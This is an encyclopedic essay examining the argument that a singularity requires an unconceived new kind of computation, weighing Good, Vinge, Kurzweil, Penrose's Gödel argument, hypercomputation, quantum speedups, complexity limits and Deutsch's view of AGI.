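# Does the singularity require a new kind of computation that cannot yet be understood? Arguments about unforeseeable paradigm shifts

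## The claim, its terms and the steps of the argument

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines more intelligent than people would cause extremely fast change. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have discussed the idea since the 1960s. Many have tried to predict when it would happen, usually by extrapolating a measured trend, such as the growth of computing power.

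One objection to predicted dates for the singularity is that machines far beyond human intelligence will need a kind of computing fundamentally different from any now in use. Nobody can yet conceive of it, so nobody can say when it will appear. On this view, a forecast based on present computers and AI methods is worthless, however careful the extrapolation.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, came close to this view in *The relationship between matter and life* (Brooks, 2001). He asked why computer models of living things never worked as well as the living things themselves, and gave four possible answers: the models might have a few wrong settings, they might be too simple, the computers might be too weak, or the models might lack something fundamental and "currently unimagined". He thought the first two unlikely and spent most of his effort on the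 last. He wrote that a single new mathematical idea might unlock the whole field, but that whether this would happen was "totally unforeseeable". Brooks was discussing AI and artificial life and did not mention a singularity. He also did not conclude that the missing idea must be a long way off, though other people have.

Two terms for the machines are often confused. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work people can do. A superintelligence is far more capable than the best people, or than large organisations, across most of that work. Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, reports that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence. He also cites Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas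 the first large language models (neural networks that learn to predict text, and the basis of today's leading AI systems) were general but barely articulate. So announcing AGI, as OpenAI partly did in September 2026, is not the same as announcing a singularity.

### Three senses of "singularity"

The oldest of the three ideas comes from the British statistician Good, who did not use the word "singularity". In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

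How explosive the growth would be depends on the strength of the feedback. If a quantity grows in proportion to its own size, it grows exponentially and doubles at fixed intervals. If it grows in proportion to the square of its size, the growth is hyperbolic and each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, the second takes six months, the third takes three months, and the curve reaches infinity at the end of the second year. Of the two, only hyperbolic growth has a singularity in the mathematical sense, and no physical process could reach it. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, points out how much this difference matters. Even if machine intelligence doubled every two years, it would need twenty years to grow a thousandfold, which is fast but hardly an explosion. Most defenders of the idea therefore assume steeper growth, so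 Thorstad asks them for correspondingly strong evidence.

Under Good's sense, the claim about new computing has to be about the first machine in the chain. Good believed the opposite. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to use "vast artificial neural circuitry" and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. He thought the machines would devise the unknown principles later: "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" This is a difficulty for anyone who uses the strangeness of superintelligent technology as a reason to doubt forecasts, because people may build the first machine by familiar means and all the strange technology may come after it. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* is more specific about the means. It distinguishes an explosion that runs on better software alone from one that also needs better chip technology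 and one that needs more chip production as well. The software version, by definition, requires no new hardware.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, so he was badly wrong about the date. But he has so far been roughly right about the kind of machine, since the strongest AI systems of 2026 are very large artificial neural networks trained partly by reward. Conceiving a technology and predicting when it will arrive therefore seem to be separate skills.

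The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the word "singularity" its current use. His paper *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993) described the creation of greater-than-human intelligence as a point "where our models must be discarded". He said science fiction writers had already encountered this point as an opaque wall across the future. The new minds would surpass people roughly as people surpass animals.

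This sense sounds the most like the claim but differs from it: Vinge's wall hides what happens after the singularity, while the claim is about when the singularity will come. Vinge kept the two questions separate. He dated the singularity from what he called an amazingly steady curve in computer hardware, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He didn't expect it to need a new kind of computing either. In his sketch of the moment it happens, the astonished researchers protest that they were only tweaking some parameters. But he said that if single neurons compute far more than most researchers supposed, the computers of 1993 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain, and the singularity might never come. In that case he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work.

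Chess shows that people may be able to foresee a machine's arrival even if they cannot predict what it will do. Yudkowsky, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), gives the strong version of Vinge's idea, in which you must play at the level of the chess computer Deep Blue to know where it will move, so the world after superintelligence is absolutely unpredictable. That may be true, but a person who could not have guessed one of Deep Blue's moves could still have followed the increase in speed that led to it. Brooks notes that the essential ideas were already in a 1965 program that examined a few thousand moves a second, and that Deep Blue examined 200 million a second when it beat the world champion in 1997.

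Ray Kurzweil, an inventor, uses "singularity" more broadly. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats it as the steep part of a long acceleration that runs through biological evolution and then through technology. Kurzweil (2005), in *The Six Epochs*, adds that growth rates will remain finite, though they will look vertical to people who have not enhanced their minds. In the 1980s he found it hard to see past the singularity, but after twenty years of thinking about it he decided that people can make meaningful statements about life after it.

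Kurzweil's forecast includes new kinds of computing. He expects that when one approach reaches its limits, another will replace it and the overall curve will continue, a pattern he thinks his chart of computing machines since 1890 shows. He already believes that the singularity needs a new paradigm, so a critic has to dispute whether the replacement will arrive on time.

Yudkowsky observes that the modest versions of the three ideas support each other, while the strong versions conflict. Smooth curves that run through 2099 are incompatible with a wall that blocks prediction and with an explosion that abandons the old pace. Refuting one idea therefore does not refute the others, so Good's feedback argument could still hold even if Kurzweil's curves are unreliable.

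### Four kinds of new computation

"A new kind of computation" is even harder to define than "singularity", but theory can help define it. A computation is a process that turns an input into an output by following fixed rules, one step at a time. Alan Turing made this idea exact in 1936 by describing a machine with a tape of squares, each holding a symbol, and a finite table of rules. At every step the machine reads one square, then follows the table's rules to write a symbol, move one square left or right and go into its next state. These steps are enough to do arithmetic, play chess and predict the next word of a sentence.

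Turing also showed that a single such machine can imitate any other if its tape holds a description of that machine. This property, called universality, is why one laptop can run any program. Given enough time and memory, an old desktop computer could compute anything that the largest data centre of 2026 can. According to the Church–Turing thesis, which most computer scientists accept, it could also carry out any procedure that a person could carry out by rule. This is a thesis rather than a theorem because "any procedure a person could carry out" has no formal definition, which a proof would need.

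Against this background, a computation can be new at four levels.

The lowest level is hardware. The transistor, which engineers at Bell Labs built in 1947, did the same switching job as the vacuum tube in less space and with less heat. In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil calls transistors "a whole different approach", which is true of the engineering, but they changed only how fast, cheaply and reliably programs ran.

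The level above hardware is method, which means a new algorithm or a new way for a machine to learn, on the same computers as before. One example is the transformer, a neural network design that researchers at Google published in 2017. It lets a model weigh each part of a text against the other parts when predicting what comes next. Modern language models developed from it. It runs on ordinary digital chips, and a 1950s computer with unlimited tape and time could in principle have run it too. A change in method can thus make an enormous practical difference without expanding what computers can compute.

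The third level is much greater speed on some problems, though not on computing in general. A quantum computer stores information in quantum states that can combine many possibilities, and a well-designed program makes the wrong answers cancel out. In 1994 Peter Shor found a quantum method for splitting large numbers into their prime factors. The number of steps it needs rises only modestly as the numbers get longer, whereas for the best digital methods of the time it rose very steeply. A digital computer could eventually do anything a quantum computer can, because it can simulate one, but the simulation quickly becomes impractical. A full description of 300 quantum bits takes more numbers than the observable universe has atoms.

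Computability is at the top. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program and input, whether the program will finish or run forever. A machine that solved it would be a hypercomputer, able to compute things no digital computer could, however long it ran. Nobody has built one or knows of a physical process that would make one possible. Roger Penrose suspects that the brain does something beyond computation, while David Deutsch argues that a universal computer could in principle simulate any physical system, including a brain.

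The levels overlap a little. A quantum computer, for example, is also new hardware, so it makes sense to place each invention at the highest level it reaches.

The most intelligent possible machine is not necessarily the hardest to imagine. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, discusses an ideal agent called AIXI, which considers every computable world it might be living in, gives simpler worlds more weight and chooses the actions with the best expected results. No computer can run AIXI exactly, but theorists can define it mathematically and prove things about it, and the report treats it as the strongest known upper bound on machine intelligence. Conversely, a missing idea about methods may be quite simple and still have occurred to no one.

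Brooks had that second possibility in mind. He distinguished "new stuff", meaning some undiscovered physical ingredient in living things, from "new mathematics", meaning an undiscovered way of describing them, and he favoured the mathematics. Brooks (2002), in *Beyond Computation*, compares the situation with astronomy in the time of Copernicus and Kepler, who had good observations and geometry but no calculus. He also gives the notion of computation itself as an example of an idea that was once missing. He says a nineteenth-century mathematician could have learned it in a few days, with none of the disbelief that quantum mechanics would have provoked in a physicist of the same period. Such an idea is unconceived, meaning that nobody has had it yet, rather than inconceivable, meaning that human minds could never grasp it.

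Much of the claim's appeal comes from switching between a weak version and a strong one. The weak version, that AI will need some new methods, is easy to believe because researchers publish new methods all the time. The strong version, that AI will need something no digital computer can do, would make present trends look irrelevant, but it has far less support. Anyone who defends the claim should say which version they mean and keep to it throughout the argument.

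### What a paradigm is

People who make the claim often put it in terms of a paradigm shift, a phrase that comes from the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn, author of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). For Kuhn, a paradigm begins as an achievement so impressive that a scientific community models its later work on it, as physicists did with Newton's mechanics. Scientists use it to judge which problems are worth attention and what a solution should look like. Most research is then "normal science", which solves puzzles within the paradigm. As results that don't fit accumulate, scientists lose confidence in the paradigm, and a rival may replace it. Kuhn held that supporters of the two paradigms partly misunderstand each other, because their standards and even the meanings of their words have changed.

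Kuhn used "paradigm" loosely. The philosopher Margaret Masterman counted twenty-one senses of the word in his book, and he later reduced them to two: the set of commitments that a community shares, and the worked examples from which students learn them.

Neither sense fits AI very well. Kuhn was describing beliefs about nature, and a physicist cannot comfortably hold Newton's and Einstein's accounts of time at once. An AI paradigm is more like a technique, so engineers can run the old one and the new one on the same test and see which scores higher. Kuhn's revolutions also don't imply that the new idea was unthinkable beforehand. He remarked that a new paradigm often exists in early form before the crisis is far along. His most famous example is the Copernican revolution, and Aristarchus had put the sun at the centre about eighteen centuries before Copernicus.

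Writers on AI still use the word "paradigm" but have dropped most of the theory behind it. Kurzweil defines a paradigm as "a method or approach to solving a problem", and his examples range from the living cell to the shrinking of transistors. By 2001 he thought that each paradigm shift took only a few years. Paradigm shifts in this sense are routine, so needing another one is no reason for pessimism.

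Genewein and colleagues are stricter. They describe the present paradigm as training large transformers to predict human-made data, tuning them in further stages, often with rewards, and giving them extra computing time when they answer. They separate "evolutions" of this paradigm, such as better memory or learning that continues after release, from true shifts, such as completely new architectures. They consider true shifts nearly impossible to predict.

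The distinction is sensible, but its boundary is unclear. The evolutions they discuss include designs that would do away with the transformer's compute-intensive way of comparing all parts of a text, which another author might well call a new architecture. Their examples of possible shifts include artificial neurons that fire in spikes, analog computing and training by reward from the start. All of these already have names and researchers working on them. Nobody can predict which of them will succeed, or whether the real successor is missing from the list. For AI, then, it seems best to reserve "paradigm shift" for the replacement of one way of building or training systems by another that is not an improved version of it, and to leave open whether anyone had thought of the replacement beforehand.

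### The argument in five steps

Laid out in order, the claim is a chain:

1. Today's computing cannot produce the singularity.
2. What is missing is a new kind of computation.
3. Nobody can yet conceive that new kind of computation.
4. So nobody can forecast when it will arrive.
5. So the singularity is far off, or else present trends say nothing about when it will come.

Step 1 depends on how much "today's computing" includes. It might mean this year's systems, the same methods with far more computing power and data (what researchers call scaling), or those methods plus a decade of ordinary improvement. Genewein and colleagues report a relatively broad consensus that the present recipe will not reach human-level AGI as it stands. But they class the missing ingredients they name, such as memory, continual learning and sound decisions in interactive settings, as evolutions. Accepting step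 1 in its narrowest reading therefore does not support step 2.

Three of Brooks's four explanations compete with step 2. A machine may fall short because of a missing idea, but also because of bad settings, too small a model or too little computing power, and the people building it may find these hard to tell apart. One of his own examples, in 2001, was general object recognition, which computer vision could hardly do. He suggested that it might need an undiscovered organising principle, and thought that a small fix, such as using five layers of artificial neurons instead of three, was unlikely to help. In 2012 a network called AlexNet, which had eight layers and was trained on more than a million images using two graphics chips, beat the older methods at recognising objects by a wide margin. Its designers did add some new techniques, and vision is only a part of intelligence, but the earlier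 failure turned out to be largely due to a lack of scale rather than a gap in human understanding.

Because step 3 includes the word "yet", it means that nobody has conceived of the idea so far, which is true of every discovery until somebody makes it. If "yet" were removed, the step would mean that people cannot conceive of the idea, and it would be hard to see how they could build the machine, though a machine might be able to build it.

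Step 4 depends on the unstated premise that you must be able to describe a discovery to forecast it. This is plausible if a forecast has to give a date and a blueprint, but less so if it only has to give a probability, which is what forecasters mostly give. Genewein and colleagues agree that paradigm shifts are close to unforecastable, but they stop at step 4. They treat a paradigm shift as one of four routes from AGI to superintelligence, alongside scaling, large groups of cooperating AI systems and AI that improves AI, so uncertainty about it does not rule out the other three.

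Step 5 has two endings that people tend to run together, and each needs support of its own.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and Mark Greaves argued in their 2011 article *The Singularity Isn't Near* that the singularity is far off. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they describe scientific advance as irregular, with "unpredictable flashes of insight" between long stretches of slow laboratory work, and they expect the singularity to be "a very long time coming". AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* explains their reasoning that human-level AI needs the right software, which must come from understanding the brain in detail, copying brains or building an equivalent from scratch. They consider the first unlikely by 2045 because neuroscience has barely begun. Unpredictability alone would not show that the singularity is far off, so their argument also needs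 this judgement about how much remains to be learned, which may be right or wrong.

The claim that trends are no evidence about the date needs a different premise, that the things people measure have no influence on how soon someone finds the missing idea. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a given sum buys grows by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on computing by about 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. Together these give a roughly tenfold yearly increase in what they call effective compute. If the missing idea will come only by luck, this figure is irrelevant to the date. If more computing power lets researchers test more ideas, or lets AI systems do some of the searching, the figure is weak evidence about the date.

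The endings also conflict. If nothing we can observe now bears on the date, nothing we can observe now shows that it is late. "Far off" is itself a forecast, and anyone who reaches it through step 4 has already accepted that nobody can make one. Similarly, no physicist can predict when a particular atom will decay, whether its half-life is one second or a billion years. Whether to expect a long wait depends on the half-life, which we can't infer from the fact that the moment of decay is unpredictable.

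## Whether thought needs more than a digital computer can do

The second step of the argument is that the missing ingredient is a new kind of computation. In its strongest form, this is the claim that when people think, their brains do something that no digital computer could do, whatever its program and however long it ran. If so, engineers could make chips faster for a thousand years without getting any closer to a thinking machine. Judging this claim requires some idea of what digital computers cannot do.

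### What following rules can achieve

The best-known limit is the halting problem. Suppose a program, H, could take the text of any program and an input for it, and always report correctly whether that program would stop or run forever. A programmer could then use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program, D runs H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text as input. D then loops forever if the answer is yes, and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it therefore does the opposite of whatever H reports it will do. H is wrong about D either way, so no program can do what H was meant to do. Turing's 1936 paper contained the essential reasoning, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) credits the logician Martin Davis with the problem in this form, which dates from the early 1950s.

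The proof shows only that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Programs can still settle many cases, and there is no sign that people can settle all of them either. A simple program can check the even numbers above two in order and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Knowing whether it stops would settle Goldbach's conjecture, which has been unsolved since 1742, so anyone who could always tell whether programs stop could settle the conjecture without doing any number theory.

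Turing's case for what became the Church–Turing thesis rested on a description of a clerk doing sums. The clerk uses a finite number of symbols, sees only a limited part of the page at once, and has a finite number of states of mind that matter to the calculation. Turing showed that one of his machines could do the work of any clerk who fits this description. Alonzo Church independently proposed a definition of calculability that seemed quite different but covered the same functions. The logician Kurt Gödel found Turing's analysis convincing, but later complained that it ignored the fact that the mind is "constantly developing", so the number of its states might grow without limit.

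The Church-Turing thesis concerns what a clerk can compute by following rules with a pencil. It does not settle what brains can do, because a brain may do other things as well. The philosopher John Searle once concluded from the thesis that a computer could simulate a brain, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Church's and Turing's arguments do not support that conclusion. Logic does not rule out machines more powerful than Turing's; only physics could. For example, an accelerating machine would take one second over its first operation and half as long over each one after that. It would complete infinitely many operations within two seconds, so it could determine whether any given program ever stops.

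### If physics is computable, so is the brain

David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist who founded the theory of quantum computing, made this a question about physics. In *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, Deutsch (1985) proposed that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. "Finite means" requires, roughly, that only a finite part of the machine moves at each step and that someone could write down the full rule for the movement. A brain is a finite physical system, so if the principle holds, then for any brain there is a program that would behave as that brain would in the same circumstances, and existing computers are the right kind of machine to run it.

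Deutsch's principle directly contradicts the strong version of the claim, which is that no such program exists. The principle does not show how to find the program, whether it would run fast enough to hold a conversation, or whether the simulation would have experiences.

Deutsch noted that a Turing machine cannot perfectly simulate a system in classical physics, because quantities such as position vary continuously, giving the system more possible states than the machine has possible inputs. He therefore chose a quantum computer as his universal simulator. The blog post *Why no AGI?* (Conscious Entities, 2015) calls this a weakness because quantum computation is a broader notion than Turing's.

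The difference matters less than it seems. Deutsch also showed that a quantum computer computes exactly the same functions of whole numbers as a Turing machine, and a digital computer can approximate continuous quantities to any desired precision. Brains are also noisy, and a neuron that receives the same stimulus twice will usually respond slightly differently the second time. A simulation with errors smaller than this variation would differ from the brain no more than the brain's own responses differ from one occasion to the next.

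Deutsch (2018), in *The Mathematicians' Misconception*, says that he proved the principle from quantum theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that he stated the power of his universal quantum computer without proof. It treats even a weaker version of the principle, which asks only for approximate simulation by a Turing machine, as an open question. Deutsch grants part of this, since he expects a better theory to replace quantum theory eventually, and nobody can prove anything about laws that are still unknown. Physicists have no agreed theory that combines quantum mechanics with gravity, and Roger Penrose looks to such a theory for what he thinks thought needs beyond digital computation.

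### Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem

The mathematical physicist Penrose developed an argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that the philosopher J. R. Lucas had published in 1961. If Lucas was right, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as people, even in principle. Penrose left more room for machines. The computer scientist John McCarthy, in *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (1995), summarized Penrose's view as the claim that nobody can construct an artificial mind without new physics, which is almost exactly the second step of the argument.

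Gödel's theorem concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules exact enough for a computer to check every proof. In 1931 Gödel showed how to construct, for any such system F that can handle basic arithmetic, a sentence G(F) that is true if and only if F cannot prove it. If F never proves anything false, it cannot prove G(F), because a proof would make G(F) false. G(F) is therefore true.

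Penrose applies the theorem to mathematicians:

1. Suppose some program captures every method by which human mathematicians can establish truths. It is equivalent to a formal system, F.
2. Mathematicians can know that F is sound, meaning that it proves only truths, because F consists of their own methods.
3. If F is sound, then G(F) is true and F cannot prove it.
4. Mathematicians can follow this reasoning, so they can establish G(F).
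5. They have now established something that F cannot, which contradicts the supposition. So there is no such program.

The disputed premise in the argument from Gödel's theorem is that mathematicians can know that their own methods are sound. The philosopher Hilary Putnam objected to an earlier version of the argument in 1960. A person can prove that *if* F is consistent, then G(F) is true, but F can prove that as well. To conclude that G(F) is true, the person also has to know that F is consistent, and if F is as complicated as the program of a human brain, she may have no way of finding out. The philosopher David Chalmers makes the related point that a mind's program might be too complex for anyone to survey even if every proof the mind produced was rigorous (Chalmers, in *Computing the thinkable*). Mathematicians have also been wrong about the soundness of much simpler systems. Gottlob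 Frege spent years building arithmetic on axioms that he took to be truths of logic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

Penrose anticipated much of this. In *Shadows of the Mind*, he formally concludes that mathematicians do not use a *knowably* sound procedure. They might still use one they could not know to be sound, and he spends much of the book trying to rule that out. He argues that engineers who built a robot mathematician would know the rules by which it learned, even if they did not understand the resulting program. In principle, they could then specify every statement the robot would ever assert with complete confidence, and apply Gödel's theorem to those statements. He gives little weight to human mistakes, because people can correct them and he is interested in what people could establish in principle.

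The point about learning rules is good, and it applies better to modern AI than to the AI of 1994. But knowing how a system learns is different from knowing that everything it learns is true. Engineers who train a language model know the training procedure in detail and still cannot guarantee that its answers are correct. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* adds the objection that whatever happens in a brain when someone intuitively grasps that a Gödel sentence is true could itself be a computation, and its steps need not resemble a proof of that sentence.

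Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, thinks that the book contains a better argument, which most critics missed and which does not require anyone to inspect F. Suppose a mathematician accepts that she is F and is certain that she is sound. She must then also trust a larger system, made up of F plus the statement that she is F. She can see that this system's Gödel sentence is true, but the system cannot prove it. Accepting that she is F therefore leads to a contradiction, because the larger system was supposed to include everything she could work out once she accepted it.

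Chalmers argues that the contradiction comes from the reasoner's certainty that she is sound. Any reasoner with that kind of certainty, he says, runs into contradiction, whether or not she is a computer. Penrose replied that the problem goes away if her certainty covers only statements that some particular computation never stops. This reply addresses the objection, but it makes the argument depend on a delicate claim about which of their own beliefs people may regard as beyond doubt, rather than on the plain observation that mathematicians can see things machines can't.

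The Stanford logician Solomon Feferman reviewed the book in *Penrose's Gödelian argument* and found technical errors in its logic. Penrose accepted corrections but maintained that his case survived them. *Orchestrated objective reduction* quotes the philosopher John Burgess, who reports a consensus among logicians that the argument is fallacious, though they don't all agree on where the fallacy lies. Burgess counts at least three points open to attack. Penrose needs all of them to hold, so disagreement about which one fails does little to help his case. The informal appeal of his case has also weakened now that AI systems running on ordinary chips have proved famous open conjectures.

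### Quantum states in the brain

A successful argument from Gödel would show only that something in the brain is not computable, so Penrose also had to find a physical process that could be responsible. Quantum objects can be in superpositions, states that combine several possibilities. Penrose proposed that gravity makes a superposition collapse to one possibility once it involves enough mass, and conjectured that the outcome follows a law that no computer could calculate. He and Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthetist, proposed that this process happens in microtubules, protein tubes that help cells keep their shape. Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland criticised both the logic and the biology in 1995. Penrose and Hameroff replied that the critics' arguments were misleading and in some important respects factually incorrect.

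The physicist Max Tegmark argued against the theory with a calculation in 2000. Collisions with surrounding particles destroy superpositions, and these collisions are frequent in the warm, wet brain. Tegmark estimated that a superposition would last about 10⁻²⁰ seconds in a firing neuron and about 10⁻¹³ seconds in a microtubule. The processes that matter for thought take roughly a thousandth to a tenth of a second, so even the longer estimate was ten billion times too short.

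In 2002, Hameroff, Scott Hagan and Jack Tuszyński replied that Tegmark had analysed a different superposition from the one in their theory, and that the right one would last between 10 and 100 microseconds. They calculated that this could rise a thousandfold, to between 10 and 100 milliseconds, which is long enough, but this assumes that ordered water around the microtubules also shields them.

But resolving this dispute would not be enough to establish the strong claim. If Tegmark is right, the proposed mechanism fails. The brain may use quantum effects if Hameroff and his colleagues are right, but ordinary quantum mechanics would still not let it compute any function that a Turing machine cannot. Penrose's argument also requires the law of collapse to be uncomputable, and there is no experimental evidence for that.

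### Missing ideas and stronger machines

Rodney Brooks suggested that models of life lack some idea nobody has yet imagined. Unlike Penrose, who is looking for new physics, Brooks favoured new mathematics, which can usually run on an existing computer. Suppose someone who had never heard of mass wrote a simulation of colliding balls. The balls would bounce in the wrong directions however fast the computer was, and the programmer might well suspect that real balls had some property beyond computation. Yet adding one number for each ball, its mass, would fix the program. Brooks's observation that the models fail is therefore evidence that they lack something, but not that what they lack is uncomputable.

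Some researchers take hypercomputers seriously. The philosopher Jack Copeland has analysed accelerating Turing machines and argues that the Church–Turing thesis does not exclude them. But by about the 145th operation, each step of such a machine would have to take less than the Planck time, roughly 5 × 10⁻⁴⁴ seconds, and no current theory describes what could happen in so short a time. István Németi and his colleagues describe a different design, based on relativity, in which a computer runs forever while gravity slows time for its user, who can therefore learn the result of an endless computation within a finite time. They say that this design conflicts with no accepted scientific principle and that people might build such a computer some day. It would still need unlimited memory and energy, and nobody suggests that the brain works this way.

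Hava Siegelmann's proposal resembles the brain more closely. In the 1990s she and Eduardo Sontag studied artificial neural networks in which the strength of a connection can be any real number, even one with infinitely many decimal places. Such networks compute exactly what Turing machines compute if the strengths are ordinary fractions, but they can do more if the strengths are arbitrary real numbers. For example, one strength could be a number whose hundredth digit is 1 if the hundredth program stops and 0 if it doesn't, and so on for every program. The network could then solve the halting problem by reading off the digits.

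Martin Davis, who formulated the halting problem, dismissed this idea in *The Myth of Hypercomputation* (2004). He pointed out that Siegelmann's networks produce uncomputable answers only because someone has put an uncomputable number into them. He also argued that nobody could ever confirm that a device was a hypercomputer, since an ordinary program could also have produced any finite set of results. Precision is a further problem for the brain. The finest measurements in physics reach fewer than twenty-five significant digits, and the strength of a synapse fluctuates far too much to be precise even to that many. A network that can rely on only the first few digits of each connection's strength cannot use any information in the later ones.

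Davis's point about inputs is very strong against Siegelmann's networks, but it doesn't cover every case. Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed in 1981 that a wave obeying a standard equation of physics can start from a computable state and evolve into an uncomputable one. More recently, Toby Cubitt and colleagues proved that no general procedure can determine whether certain model materials have a gap between their lowest energy level and the next, even when the numbers describing the material are computable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says it is unknown whether Pour-El and Richards's starting conditions can occur in nature, and that Cubitt concedes his models are somewhat artificial.

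His point about confirmation is weaker, and Deutsch had already called it a fallacy in 1985. Deutsch argued that people trust a pocket calculator because they trust the physics behind its design, and that checking its answers against another machine only moves the question to that machine. If a well-tested theory implied that some device computed an uncomputable function, people would have the same kind of reason to trust it. Hypercomputation remains logically possible, but no such device exists, no accepted theory would let anyone build one, and no task performed by a human brain requires one.

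### What quantum computers add

Quantum computers, unlike hypercomputers, exist. They compute no new functions but add speed, which popular accounts often exaggerate. *David Deutsch*, a profile from BCS, the British professional body for computing, describes a quantum computer as performing a calculation on all possible inputs in the time an ordinary computer needs for one. This is partly true, but a measurement at the end returns only one result, picked at random unless the program has made the right one much more likely. The skill in quantum programming is making the right result likely, and people know how to do this well only for certain problems.

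Lov Grover's 1996 quantum search method speeds up searches even when a problem has no helpful structure. Suppose exactly one of a trillion possible keys opens a lock, and the only way to find it is to try keys. An ordinary computer needs half a trillion tries on average. Grover's method begins with an equal superposition of all the keys. Each key has an amplitude, a number whose square is the probability that a measurement will return that key, and every amplitude starts at one millionth, the square root of one trillionth. Each step reverses the sign of the right key's amplitude and then reflects all the amplitudes about their average. At first, this raises the right key's amplitude by about two millionths per step and slightly lowers the others. After about 785,000 steps, the right key's amplitude is close to one and a measurement will almost certainly return it.

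In general, searching N candidates with Grover's method takes about √N steps. Charles Bennett and colleagues proved in the 1990s that no quantum method can do substantially better on such a search. This greatly reduces the number of steps, but it doesn't make hard problems easy. With a trillion trillion keys, the method would still need about a trillion steps. Each step may also be slow. If each took 640,000 times as long as an ordinary try, the two computers in the example would finish at about the same time. For some other problems, such as factoring, the quantum gain is much larger. A superintelligence would no doubt use both methods, but nothing suggests that it would have to be a quantum computer itself.

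### Whether hard problems limit superintelligence

Even if computers can in principle do everything a brain can, a sceptic may argue that many problems are so hard that no machine will get far ahead of people. A standard example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 60 million billion different routes, and each additional city multiplies the number. Computer scientists call problems like this NP-hard, and most expect that no method will solve every case quickly.

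The writer Ramez Naam used this kind of reasoning to argue against a sudden intelligence explosion. In a post quoted in the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, he supposes that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. On that assumption, an AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could design a successor only 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

That figure depends on how much work the AI does. Suppose a team of intelligence 1 builds an AI of intelligence 2, which on Naam's assumption takes four units of effort. In the same time, the AI can supply eight units, enough to build a successor of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. The next one reaches about 3.4, and the series levels off at 4. Naam is therefore right that growth on this assumption slows down instead of running away, as his later calculations also showed. But the limit is four times the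 original team's intelligence, and it rises in proportion to the available computing power, so ten times the hardware would raise it to 40. If the difficulty of designing minds rose exponentially, the limits would be much lower, but nobody has measured how it rises.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* focuses on the gap between complexity theory and practical problems. Hardness results usually concern the worst case and an exactly optimal answer, and people seldom need either. Programs have found the shortest possible tour of 85,900 cities, and a tour of 1,904,711 cities around the world that is within 0.05 per cent of the shortest possible length. The theory also deliberately ignores constant factors, so one agent can work a million times faster than another even when the difficulty grows just as steeply for both. A small advantage can also have large consequences, as in chess or an auction. The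 essay also quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who observes that robots would not need to solve NP problems efficiently to defeat humanity, only to have better imperfect shortcuts than the ones evolution gave people.

Chess and Go are the clearest evidence for this. In their general form, on boards of any size, both are extremely hard in the theoretical sense, yet machines have for years played both far better than any person without solving either. Hardness does set limits, and even a superintelligence could not crack a well-chosen code by trying every key or solve the halting problem. But these limits apply to people too, and there is no reason to think people are anywhere near them.

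### Deutsch's missing explanation

Deutsch rejects the strong version of step 2 but still believes that something fundamental is missing. In an essay on the website of the Oxford Martin School (2012), he argues that AGI must be possible because of the universality of computation, but that the field had made "no progress whatever" in six decades. He says that he and most researchers in quantum computing don't find it plausible that quantum effects, or physics beyond them, explain what is special about the human brain. He thinks the missing piece is philosophical. People create new explanations by guessing and then criticising their guesses, as the philosopher Karl Popper described, and nobody knows how that works in enough detail to program it.

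He has held this view through the rise of language models. In Sana's *The beginning of infinity*, a podcast interview, he says that brains, chess engines and language models are all the same at the level of hardware, and that AGI is the one kind of program people do not understand "even in principle". He finds language models very useful and thinks they may have doubled his writing speed, but considers them almost the opposite of AGI. He is waiting for a theory of what general intelligence is, and doesn't expect to see signs of AGI in a machine's behaviour.

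Deutsch's main reason is that an ordinary program has a specification. A programmer who wants to convert temperatures knows in advance which outputs are correct. But nobody can list the acceptable new explanations of a mystery in advance, because they would have to create the explanations first. Deutsch concludes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that programmers will have to stop defining a testable objective and training a program to meet it.

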